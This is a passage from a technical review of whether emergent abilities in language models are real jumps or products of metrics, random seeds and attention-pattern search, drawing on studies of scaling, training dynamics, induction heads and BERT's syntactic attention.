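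Wei and colleagues knew that the choice of score might matter. They measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-bench tasks and found that it fell even among small models whose scores had not improved. They did not think the choice of score fully explained the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where a model picks from a few options and doesn't have to write a long answer.

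### How an all-or-nothing score turns steady progress into a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the score itself produces such jumps. Suppose that a model's accuracy on each token, p, rises smoothly with its number of parameters N as

p = exp[−(c/N)^a],

where c and a are positive constants. If an answer counts as correct only when all L of its tokens are right, and errors on different tokens are independent, the expected score is p^L. For a ten-token answer this gives:

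| Accuracy per token | Loss per token (nats) | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the five errors in an average answer but adds only 11 points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 removes 1.5 errors and adds 49 points.

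The GPT-3 addition scores allow a rough check of the formula, which implies that minus the logarithm of the score falls as a power of model size, whatever the length of the answer. Between 6 and 13 billion parameters, this quantity fell from 4.61 to 2.53, which gives an exponent of a = 0.78. Extrapolating to 175 billion parameters predicts a score of about 72%, and the model scored 80%. The published scores are rounded to whole percentages, which alone could shift the prediction by about 12 points either way.

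Smooth progress can therefore account for most of the rise from 8% to 80%, given that the larger model was more than 13 times the size of the smaller one and the comparison includes no model in between. This check is weak because two of the three scores were used to choose the constants. Schaeffer and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's errors on different tokens are not really independent.

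### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four models from the GPT-3 and InstructGPT family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit ones. Exact-match accuracy showed the familiar jump when the answer had four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. On this measure, performance improved smoothly with size.

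For its second test, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" surveyed the metrics in BIG-bench using an "emergence score", which divides the range of a model family's results by the size of a typical step between neighbouring models. Five models with results of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 60 would have an emergence score of 59, because the range is 59 and the typical step is 1. If the results rose almost evenly from 1 to 60, the emergence score would be about 4. At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps by this measure. In a separate list that Wei had compiled by hand, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, which counts only the option that the model ranks first, accounted for more than 92% of the jumps.

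These shares would be more informative alongside a count of how often BIG-bench uses each metric, because if the two metrics are very common, they would account for many jumps whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues got a more direct result by rescoring LaMDA on tasks where its multiple-choice grade jumped. The jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities that a model assigns to the options.

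The third test in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where nobody had reported any. The researchers trained small networks of increasing size to compress photographs through a narrow layer and reconstruct them. The average error fell smoothly with size, but when they counted a reconstruction as successful only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the success rate rose abruptly. The success rate rose in a similar way when a network had to classify several handwritten characters correctly in a row. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created the jumps reported in language models.

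Small test sets make the effect worse. A model that gets half its tokens right will produce about one correct ten-token answer in a thousand. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 91% chance of scoring zero, so the test probably won't show its progress up to that point. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^L predicts.

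A few apparent jumps could also arise by chance, because BIG-bench allows so many comparisons. It has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations, though the paper puts the total at about a million.

Schaeffer and colleagues softened their conclusion between versions. In the May 2023 preprint, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the version published at NeurIPS, they said it might be responsible for some of them and accepted that others might be genuine, for instance if the scaling law itself changes slope at some size.

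A jump in test scores can matter in practice even if the metric explains it. Windows on Theory compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks have several steps that must all succeed, and people often don't know what those steps are until someone has solved the task. An accurate forecast of a model's loss may therefore be little help in predicting which tasks it will be able to complete.

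### Counting rare successes

If small models make progress that ordinary tests miss, sampling enough answers should reveal it. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to each question until one or two pass, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts, and estimates the pass rate as the number of passes divided by the number of attempts.

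Some small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test had pass rates of around 1 in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with size. Because lucky guesses are a concern at such low rates, Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as "it", from a test that asks for the film described by a row of emoji.

On three tasks, including the emoji test that others had cited as an example of emergence, pass rates closely followed a formula like Schaeffer and colleagues' p^L. A fit to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters predicted that the 2.4-billion-parameter model would score 5.987% on programming, and it scored 5.990%. Three other predictions were off by 2%, 3% and 19%.

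But smooth progress did not always follow the formula, under which a plot of log(−log(pass rate)) against log N is a straight line. Hu and colleagues also used eight tasks that require a model to follow unusual patterns given in the prompt. On five of them, the line bent downwards, a pattern they call accelerated emergence, which means that the rate of improvement increased with model size. The other three tasks lacked usable measurements for one or two of the smallest models, which never passed within the limit.

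Multi-step scoring does not explain the bend. Hu and colleagues prove that the line bends the other way if each step follows its own version of the formula. Improvement on the easy steps helps at first, but further gains depend increasingly on the hardest step.

They suggest instead that a model may contain several circuits for a task and succeed if the best one does. Suppose the negative logarithm of the pass rate is 5/N^0.2 for one circuit and 50/N^0.8 for another, with N in arbitrary units. Both circuits have a pass rate of about 10% at N = 46. At ten times that size, the first would reach 23% and the second 69%. The model's pass rate is continuous where the circuits cross, but its slope changes, just as the slope for the shortest code changed when the rule for modular addition overtook the table.

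That would be a real change in how a model solves a task without a jump in its score, but there is little evidence for it. A curve based on two circuits fitted the results better than a single power law, but it also has more adjustable constants. Hu and colleagues describe their own validation as superficial, and each of the eight tasks had only 20 test questions. Their method requires tasks that random guessing almost never solves, so it cannot show what happens on multiple-choice tests.

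### A threshold in the training loss

The strongest reply to the metric explanation comes from multiple-choice tests. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against training loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. About every 43 billion tokens, they saved a copy of each model and tested it on 12 sets of questions.

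On all 12 test sets, the three models' scores lay on nearly the same curve, so a small model did about as well as a large one with the same loss. On eight sets, including general knowledge and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a set of Chinese exams), GSM8K (mathematical word problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed gradually.

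Du and colleagues checked the two examination sets with continuous measures. The probability a model assigned to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold, then rose. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this did not reflect any ability to identify the correct answers.

A model's Brier score can improve even if the model learns nothing about the questions. With four options, a model that always gives each a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75, where lower is better. A model that always gives 40% to option A and 20% to each of the others scores 0.78 on average if the right answers are evenly spread. It can improve to 0.75 by dropping its preference for A. Some of the smooth improvement in LaMDA's Brier scores could have a similar cause.

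This is the test-score evidence that most favours the compression argument, because training loss is a code length. A loss of 2.2 is about 3.2 bits per token if it is measured in nats, as is usual. Among models trained on the same number of tokens, larger ones have lower loss, so a threshold in loss appears as a threshold in size. Smaller models can also pass the loss threshold with better training. Du and colleagues note that LLaMA-13B outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training with less compute but on more tokens and better-filtered data.

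The four matching tests form two closely related pairs, so they are weaker evidence of a universal threshold than four independent tests would be. The value of 2.2 also depends on the training text and on how the tokenizer splits it, so it does not carry over to other model families.

Du and colleagues observed the crossings during three training runs. They also trained 28 models of up to 6 billion parameters on as many as 500 billion tokens each, but these stayed close to chance on the four tests. The evidence for a threshold is therefore primarily about training time, and it extends to model size only because the three curves coincide.

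Scores rose gradually once the loss fell below the threshold, so the measurements resemble magnetisation growing from zero in cooling iron more than condensation. Du and colleagues' formula describes the shape of this curve but does not explain it. The formula sets the normalised score to zero when the loss is above the threshold and increases the score as the loss falls further below it.

They suspect the four tests differ from the others in their difficulty. Krakauer and colleagues report another proposal, that larger models simply become better at using the examples in a prompt and at following instructions. Better use of examples cannot be the whole explanation, because scores on the reading and general-knowledge tests, which also included examples, improved from the start.

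### When easy and hard questions cancel out

A flat average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, compared 56 models from many families on six multiple-choice tasks. They used a version of the Brier score that depends only on the probability of the correct option relative to the other options. They then grouped the questions by how well models below the threshold had done on them.

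On the hardest questions, performance followed a U shape, first getting worse with scale and then improving. On the easiest questions, it improved, got worse and then improved again. Below the threshold, the two patterns roughly cancelled out, so the average barely moved. The average started to rise at about the scale where performance on the easiest questions began to improve for the second time. For MMLU, this was around 3 × 10²² operations of training compute.

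One of the hard questions is to complete the sentence "The second law of thermodynamics tells us that heat doesn't flow from". Small models gave an average probability of 18% to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy", and 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct if the sentence had "does" instead of "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but fails to account for the negation can do worse than random guessing. Wu and Lo propose that such distractions explain the initial decline on hard questions.

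For the easy questions, they point to double descent, where a network's test error falls, rises as the network begins to overfit, and falls again as it grows. Krakauer and colleagues caution against inferring emergence from this pattern, because even ordinary linear regression can produce it.

Sorting the questions by difficulty may create part of the effect, because Wu and Lo measured difficulty with the same small models whose curves they then drew. Suppose small models tend to make the same guesses and grow more confident in them with size. Questions where the shared guess is right will look easy and show improving scores at first, while the rest will look hard and show falling scores. Both trends will weaken once the models start to learn the answers. One question in MMLU's easiest group asks roughly how many Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. Small models favoured the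 correct answer, 90%, but they also gave steadily less probability to the lower percentages listed after it. This looks more like a bias towards large numbers or early options than historical knowledge. Sorting the questions with one set of models and drawing the curves with another would help separate the effect of shared guesses from real differences in difficulty.

Whatever causes the U shapes, the overall averages help show whether the jumps depend on the metric. On Persian question-answering, the continuous score improved smoothly even though accuracy jumped. On MMLU and a multiple-choice version of the arithmetic test, the continuous score still rose sharply past the threshold. Wu and Lo could anticipate the rise on MMLU from models below the threshold by using polynomial curves for the easy and hard groups, so the rise was more predictable than the usual definition of emergence allows.

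### When does a score count as an order parameter?

*How to Compress AI Timelines* answers the metric critique by arguing that physicists also have to choose an observable that shows a transition. It's true that a smooth curve of token edit distance does not rule out a reorganisation inside the model. But a jump in a score is not enough to make that score an order parameter, because a pass mark can also produce a jump.

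Moving a test's pass mark helps to distinguish a sudden change from a smooth one. At atmospheric pressure, water's density drops from about 960 kilograms per cubic metre to about 0.6 when it boils at 100 °C. A density test with a pass mark of 10 kilograms per cubic metre changes its result at that temperature, and so does one with a pass mark of 500. If the density changed smoothly with temperature, the two results would change at different temperatures.

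Exact-match scoring can show a jump even when models improve smoothly with size. In Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, the model size needed to score 50% grows as L^(1/a), where L is the length of the answer in tokens. With a = 0.78, the value from the GPT-3 addition scores, doubling the length requires a model 2.4 times larger. The location of the jump therefore depends on the length of the required answer, even when the models are the same.

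An order parameter should also agree with other measures of the same change. When steam condenses, measurements of density, heat and the bending of light all show the change at the same temperature. GPT-3's arithmetic fails this test, because its performance jumps abruptly under one way of scoring the answers but not under another. The results for MMLU are more consistent. Du et al. and Wu and Lo used different models and different continuous scores, and both found a rise after a long flat stretch. However, their measures are less independent than density and heat, since each is calculated from the probabilities that a model gives to the same few options.

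Physicists can also explain why density changes at the boiling point. The liquid is the stable phase below that temperature, and its molecules are packed closely together. A jump in a test score would have to be explained by a change inside the model, and none of the studies of test scores above measured such a change. Hu and colleagues describe circuits that would qualify, but they inferred those circuits from the shape of a curve.

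Krakauer and colleagues describe a more promising kind of evidence from unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on convolutional networks, which are often used for images. The spectrum of a network's weights shows how strongly the network uses each independent pattern. At the size where error peaks in double descent, this spectrum changes from an exponential decline to a power law. If this result holds up, it would link a feature of the error curve to a reorganisation of the network, although not yet in a language model.

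Finally, a phase transition should sharpen as the system grows, but the exact-match formula does not predict a sharper rise in scores for longer answers. Changing the answer length L shifts the curve along the logarithmic size axis without changing its shape. With a = 0.78, model size must increase roughly fiftyfold for a score to climb from 10% to 90%, whether the answer has 2 tokens or 200.

Du and colleagues' results can also be used to look for sharpening, with loss as the control parameter and model size corresponding to system size. If a smooth crossover in small models became a true transition in very large ones, the 32-billion-parameter model should have a steeper curve around a loss of 2.2 than the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Instead, the curves were hard to tell apart over a 21-fold range of sizes. This could still fit a continuous transition that was already too sharp at 1.5 billion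 parameters for the measurements to show any rounding. Testing that would require much smaller models that reach the same loss, but the smallest ones Du and colleagues trained, with 300 million parameters, never scored above chance on these tests.

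## Repeating a training run with different random seeds

Studies that compare models of different sizes usually train one model at each size. If a smaller model fails a test and a larger one passes, models of the smaller size may be unable to do the task, or that run may have been unlucky. Using the same seed at every size doesn't solve this. As Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, the starting weights a seed produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another.

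The random seed has little effect on a model's overall loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 across seeds in the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model. Average test scores can also be steady. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tests. Scores on individual tests can vary much more. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences in benchmark accuracy between runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when every run saw the data in the same order.

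### How a gradual change in luck can look like a jump

Suppose each run either succeeds at a task and scores 90%, or fails and scores 0%. The chance of success rises evenly over five model sizes, each twice as large as the one before.

| Relative size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 45% | 0% or 90% |
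| 8 | 70% | 63% | 90% |
| 16 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single jump, with failures below some size and successes above it. The jump may fall between sizes 1 and 2 or between sizes 8 and 16, so two researchers could disagree about the threshold by a factor of eight. In another 41% of cases, a larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded. Seeing the steady rise in the average requires many runs at each size. At the middle size, ten runs estimate the chance of success with a standard error of 16 percentage points, and 200 runs reduce this to 3.5.

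Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in small transformers that learned to add. They trained models from 200 seeds at each size on numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one low and one high. As the models became wider or deeper, the most common score jumped, while the average score and the share of runs scoring above 20% mostly rose gradually. In a counting task with 250 seeds, scores jumped suddenly across sizes for some seeds and followed a nearly straight line for others.

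There was also a real threshold in model size. No model below it could add the longer numbers, and the high cluster appeared suddenly once models had three layers or two attention heads per layer. However, most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have overestimated the minimum size. Layers and heads also come in whole numbers, so there are no intermediate sizes for testing how sharp the threshold is.

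Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. The clusters therefore do not come from all-or-nothing scoring, which, according to the metric critique, causes many apparent jumps.

### From arithmetic to language

Training a large language model hundreds of times costs too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from the 500-million-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an openly available language model. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random ones, then trained it further on news text mixed with exam questions from MMLU, using 80 seeds for each mixture.

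With 5% exam questions in the mixture, most runs scored close to zero on MMLU. With 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above 25%, the level of random guessing among four options. A score near zero therefore means the model rarely gave a valid answer. The clusters mainly separate runs that relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question, a more modest ability than knowing the answers, from runs that did not. The runs also shared most of their pretrained weights, so they were not as independent as full training runs would be.

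The distribution of loss on MMLU questions across seeds also had more than one peak, while that of training loss had only one. The compression argument treats training loss as the code length, so a similar code length does not guarantee similar abilities. Du and colleagues' finding that models with the same loss have similar scores rested on one main run at each of three sizes. More seeds would show how much individual runs depart from their curve.

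A grammar task shows that larger models can become more consistent without all becoming correct. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions. For "The dog that can swim will bark", the correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb, which gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The training questions fitted both rules. On test sentences where the two rules gave different answers, three-layer models clustered around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

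Runs that fall into two clusters at one model size can still be consistent with a phase transition, because a small physical system near a first-order transition can also be in either of two states. These experiments cannot check whether the transition sharpens as the system grows, because they use model size as the control parameter.

### Finding the step at which an ability appears

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the use of repeated runs to training time, studying Pythia, a family of openly documented language models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) had added nine training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten per size. The runs differ in both their starting weights and their data order. Each run lasts 143,000 steps and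 has 154 checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, with the later ones 1,000 steps apart.

Baherwani and colleagues located the start of an ability as follows:

1. They gave the final checkpoint a single prompt and counted the ability as present if the model ranked the correct next token first.
2. If it did, they tested a checkpoint halfway through the run, then continued with the earlier or later half until they found the first checkpoint that succeeded. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. It assumes that a model keeps an ability once it has gained it, which they checked.
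3. They estimated the step of emergence as the midpoint between that checkpoint and the one before it.

In the repetition task, the prompt contains a sequence ending in 9, followed by the same sequence without the 9, which the model has to supply. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million solved it, but some smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned the task at widely different training steps, though larger models learned it earlier on average. Success may still not be certain at the two sizes where every run solved the task, since a true success rate of 74% would produce ten successes in ten runs about one time in twenty.

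The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. Similar jumps occurred when models completed a word that had appeared earlier, continued a numbered list, or worked out which of two people in a sentence received something. These jumps appear in the probability itself, so they do not depend on counting only the top-ranked token. But the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens, so a change spread over several hundred steps would look instantaneous.

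To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first successful checkpoint with the one before it. They ran both on the same prompt and copied each head's attention pattern (its weights over the earlier tokens) from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, one head at a time, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They excluded heads that merely shifted attention to the first token and ranked the others by how much the copying raised the probability of the correct answer. Copying the top 16 heads' patterns together restored most of the ability. In the repetition task, two of the heads had learned to attend to the previous token and to the token to be copied, and no single head was enough to restore the ability.

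The earlier model could therefore already use the right information once attention had selected it. This is causal evidence, but patching helps the model considerably, because in a copying task an attention pattern that points to the token to be copied nearly identifies the answer. The researchers also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure recovery. Across several copying prompts, the sets of important heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for random sets, though in one run the overlap was barely above chance.

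Baherwani and colleagues used single prompts, which limits what the timing shows. Different prompts for the same task became solvable at different steps, so a score averaged over many prompts would rise more gradually. This may explain why van der Wal and colleagues found similar average accuracy across seeds, with only two exceptions, both at 410 million parameters. They also argue that core language functions appear at a consistent stage of training, around step 1,000 or soon after. A model can become able to solve a given prompt at a random time even if its broader progress is regular. The tasks are all elementary and the models are all small, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to more sophisticated abilities.

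### Giving a network the right attention pattern

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues built two tasks that each have one. In one of them, the sparse linear map, a model sees 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1, and the model has to discover which three. The loss of a one-layer transformer stayed flat for long periods and dropped whenever the model learned another output bit. During one such drop, two heads changed from nearly uniform attention to attention on the correct inputs. The order and timing of the drops varied with the seed.

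The other task uses cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell's next value depends on a small group of neighbouring cells. A lookup table gives that value, and the model has to infer from earlier rows which of up to 256 tables is in use. With longer rows, the models went longer without progress, and their loss then dropped more sharply. With 512 cells per row, they made no progress in 10,000 steps.

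Baherwani and colleagues then added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions. With the bonus, the loss on the linear map fell smoothly and almost immediately. When each output depended on eight of the 16 inputs, a model that had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus converged in under 1,000 with it. Models also learned the automaton with 512 cells, and the plateau shrank to about 100 steps regardless of row length.

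Gopalani and Hu (2025) had introduced this kind of intervention in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*. They mainly trained models to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence and keep the remainder after division by 17. The share of attention on the correct positions rose while the loss barely moved, so progress was more gradual than the loss curve suggested. Multiplying the attention weights on those positions by 10 shortened the plateau, and multiplying by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. Starting with the finished attention pattern removed the plateau, but starting with the finished feed-forward layer or embeddings did not.

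These interventions resemble the seeding that Wissner-Gross proposes, because structure from a finished solution speeds up learning. As in the grokking experiments, they also make learning much less abrupt. Training a model on artificial sequences before it sees any text is a less direct form of seeding. In a small trial with four random seeds, Baherwani and colleagues found that this helped models learn to complete repeated words earlier but did not consistently help with numbered lists. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, a similar stage using sequences of nested brackets raised the average test score of a 3-billion-parameter model by 1.7 to 1.9 points in three runs, while its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

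### Why the right pattern is hard to find

Attention that should focus on one token among hundreds usually starts out spread almost evenly. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analysed a simple model in which the input is a list of T random vectors, each with d numbers, and the answer depends only on the last vector. Let w measure how far the output weights have aligned with the correct ones, and let a be the attention score of the last vector minus that of the others. Both start at zero, and early in training they follow

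dw/dt = (1 + a)/τ and da/dt = w/τ, where τ = T√d.

The solution is w = sinh(t/τ) and a = cosh(t/τ) − 1. At t = 0.1τ, w is 0.10 but a is only 0.005, because attention receives no useful signal until the output weights have begun to align. Each then speeds up the other, so both grow exponentially, and the loss drops sharply after a long plateau. Doubling the context length T roughly doubles the length of the plateau. Ordinary transformers behaved similarly, although their plateau length scaled with different powers of T and d.

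Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) prove a related result in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* for a transformer that has to decide whether a word contains a particular symbol. The transformer fails if one training step on attention comes before all the training of the output layer. It succeeds if one step on the output layer comes first, followed by one on attention and then further output training. Gopalani and Hu had left open why attention learns slowly. These two simple models give a possible reason, which is that attention cannot learn what to attend to until later parts of the network can make some use of its output.

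Larger models may find the pattern sooner because they can try more candidates at once. Baherwani and colleagues found that adding heads of a given size lowered the final loss on both of their synthetic tasks, and they suggest that each head searches independently. If each head had a 5% chance of finding the pattern during a run, a model with two heads would succeed in about 10% of runs and one with 45 heads in about 90%. Success could then rise gradually, as in the earlier example, without any change in how models work. But heads are not fully independent in practice. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion found that all the heads first focused on the most useful positions and only later specialised.

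In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023), Edelman, Goel and colleagues give this idea a firmer mathematical basis for feed-forward networks. The network must find which k of n switches control a light, when flipping any one of those k switches always changes the light's state. They prove an upper limit on the chance of success for the hardest choice of switches and worst-case noise in the gradients. The limit is proportional to the number of parameters and the number of training steps, and inversely proportional to the number of possible sets of switches. More data raises the limit by making the gradients more precise. In experiments with 50 runs per setting, networks succeeded more often when they were wider or trained on more data.

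### Telling search from compression

Search difficulty can explain why abilities appear abruptly, even if compression plays no causal role. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because they predict jumps in similar tasks. In the linear map, knowing two of the three relevant inputs does not help predict the output, so a partial rule saves no bits and also gives gradient descent very little signal.

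They differ about what should control the timing. There are 560 ways to choose three inputs out of 16, so naming one choice takes 9.1 bits. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight, so naming one takes 13.7 bits. For all 16 outputs, the description grows only from 146 to 218 bits, and in both cases the rule becomes shorter than a list of answers within 14 examples. But the number of candidates for each output grows 23-fold, and the model with eight inputs per output made almost no progress. Training did not find the rule even though compression strongly favoured it. These lengths assume a language that can name sets of inputs directly, and the same rule may take more bits to express in a network's weights.

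The cellular automata results support the same conclusion. With four possible values per cell and a window of three cells, each lookup table has 64 entries of two bits, so every extra table adds 128 bits to learn. Baherwani and colleagues found that the number of tables mostly did not affect the length of the initial plateau, while longer rows extended it without changing the tables. More tables may still lengthen training after the plateau. Gopalani and Hu used new examples at every training step and no weight decay, so the plateau in their experiments did not depend on memorised answers or explicit pressure to shrink the weights.

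The amount of data may still determine which structure is worth learning. Yüksel and colleagues trained transformers to predict tokens from several groups of earlier positions. The models learned the groups in stages, from most to least informative. With less training data, the best-performing checkpoints had completed fewer stages and relied on fewer positions. This resembles the two-part codes, in which more data justify a longer rule. Compression could therefore help determine which solution is best for the available data, while the search determines when a network reaches it.

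An experiment could separate these roles by briefly supplying the correct attention pattern and then withdrawing it. If the ability survived, the network would have needed help only to find the solution. If it faded, something else would also have been holding the ability back. Researchers could also apply DeMoss and colleagues' measure of compressed size to many runs at the same model size and training step. If compression drives the change, runs whose weights are becoming simpler should gain the ability sooner, and stronger pressure to simplify the weights should make it appear earlier even with context length and the number of heads fixed.

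## Measurements inside language models during training

Baherwani and colleagues traced a few abilities to particular attention heads by comparing neighbouring checkpoints. Other researchers have tracked a single structure, or a summary of all of a model's internal activity, through an entire training run. Their results bear on whether new structure forms suddenly and whether compression produces it.

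### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that gives each position information about the token before it. At the second "cat", the induction head attends to "sat", because the token before it was "cat", and copies it. A standard one-layer model can't do this, because the induction head has to read the earlier head's output.

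The mechanism is a rule that works for any pair of tokens, even a pair that never occurred in training. By contrast, a table of successors for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need room for 2.5 billion pairs. The mechanism is therefore a good example of the compact structure that should form if the compression argument is correct.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training. They tested each attention head on a repeated sequence of random tokens, so that only the repetition could help prediction. A head counted as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the earlier occurrence and raised that token's logit. They also measured in-context learning, or how much better a model predicts late in a text than early in it, as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. A difference of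 −0.4 nats would mean that the model typically gives the 500th token 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th.

In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Most of the improvement in the in-context learning score came in the same window and produced a visible bump in the training loss curve. All these quantities are continuous, so the jump was not caused by a pass/fail scoring threshold.

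The change is fast compared with a whole training run, but the number of tokens the model has seen doubles while it happens. With checkpoints as far apart as Pythia's, a change this fast would look like a jump. It also happens at about the same point in training for small and large models. Comparing finished models with two or more layers would therefore show no size threshold, because all of them go through the change early in training.

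Two changes that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. When they disabled induction heads in small trained models, in-context learning fell greatly. When they changed the architecture to alter whether and when the heads could form, the improvement in in-context learning shifted to match. They rate the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, and as medium but still causal for small models that also have feed-forward layers.

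For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is only correlational. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the heads in these models match similar tokens as well as identical ones, which would let them do more than literal copying. Another mechanism that forms during the same period of training, such as a general ability to combine heads from different layers, could account for part of the improvement in in-context learning.

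They did not measure whether the models became simpler as the heads formed. The search explanation also predicts a sudden start, because an induction head is of little use until the earlier head supplies the information it needs.

### Attention to grammatical neighbours

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) went further by intervening during training. They studied BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. To predict "nests" in "builds ugly nests", BERT is likely to rely on "builds" and "ugly". Some of its attention heads specialise in such links, one attending to adjectives and another to the objects of verbs. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure.

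To measure it, they treated the attention patterns of the best-matching heads as a grammatical analysis and counted how many words those patterns linked to the correct neighbour. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test made of pairs of similar sentences in which only one is grammatical. The model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher score.

In all three training runs, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attention score rose sharply at the start of the drop, then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and BLiMP accuracy began to rise rapidly soon afterwards. Each step used 256 sequences of 512 tokens, so the drop ran from about 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens, inside the window for induction heads. This overlap may be a coincidence, since BERT learns a different task and predicts only 15% of the tokens.

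Chen and colleagues located each break as the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

where f is the measured quantity and Δ a fixed number of steps. This picks out the point of greatest acceleration, and every curve has one, however smooth. The formula can date a jump but cannot show that one occurred. Better evidence comes from the curves themselves, because almost all of the rise in the attention score fell within a brief window in every run. The breaks also remained when the researchers used continuous measures of ability.

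They also tracked the complexity of the model's representations by measuring their intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many numbers are needed to specify a representation's position among its neighbours. Complexity fell for most of training and dropped steeply just before the attention structure appeared, as the compression argument would suggest. But it increased between that point and the later rise in BLiMP accuracy, which measures grammatical ability.

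To test cause, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words:

- Penalising it throughout training prevented the rapid rise in BLiMP accuracy and left the model worse in the long run.
- Rewarding it throughout lowered the loss early on but produced a worse model later.
- Penalising it for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better model at step 100,000 than ordinary training did, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

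With the penalty in place, the loss had an earlier break at about step 6,000, which the researchers attribute to a competing strategy that the grammatical heads normally suppress. Models did worst when the penalty ended during that break. Keeping the penalty on past the break permanently prevented the grammatical structure from forming.

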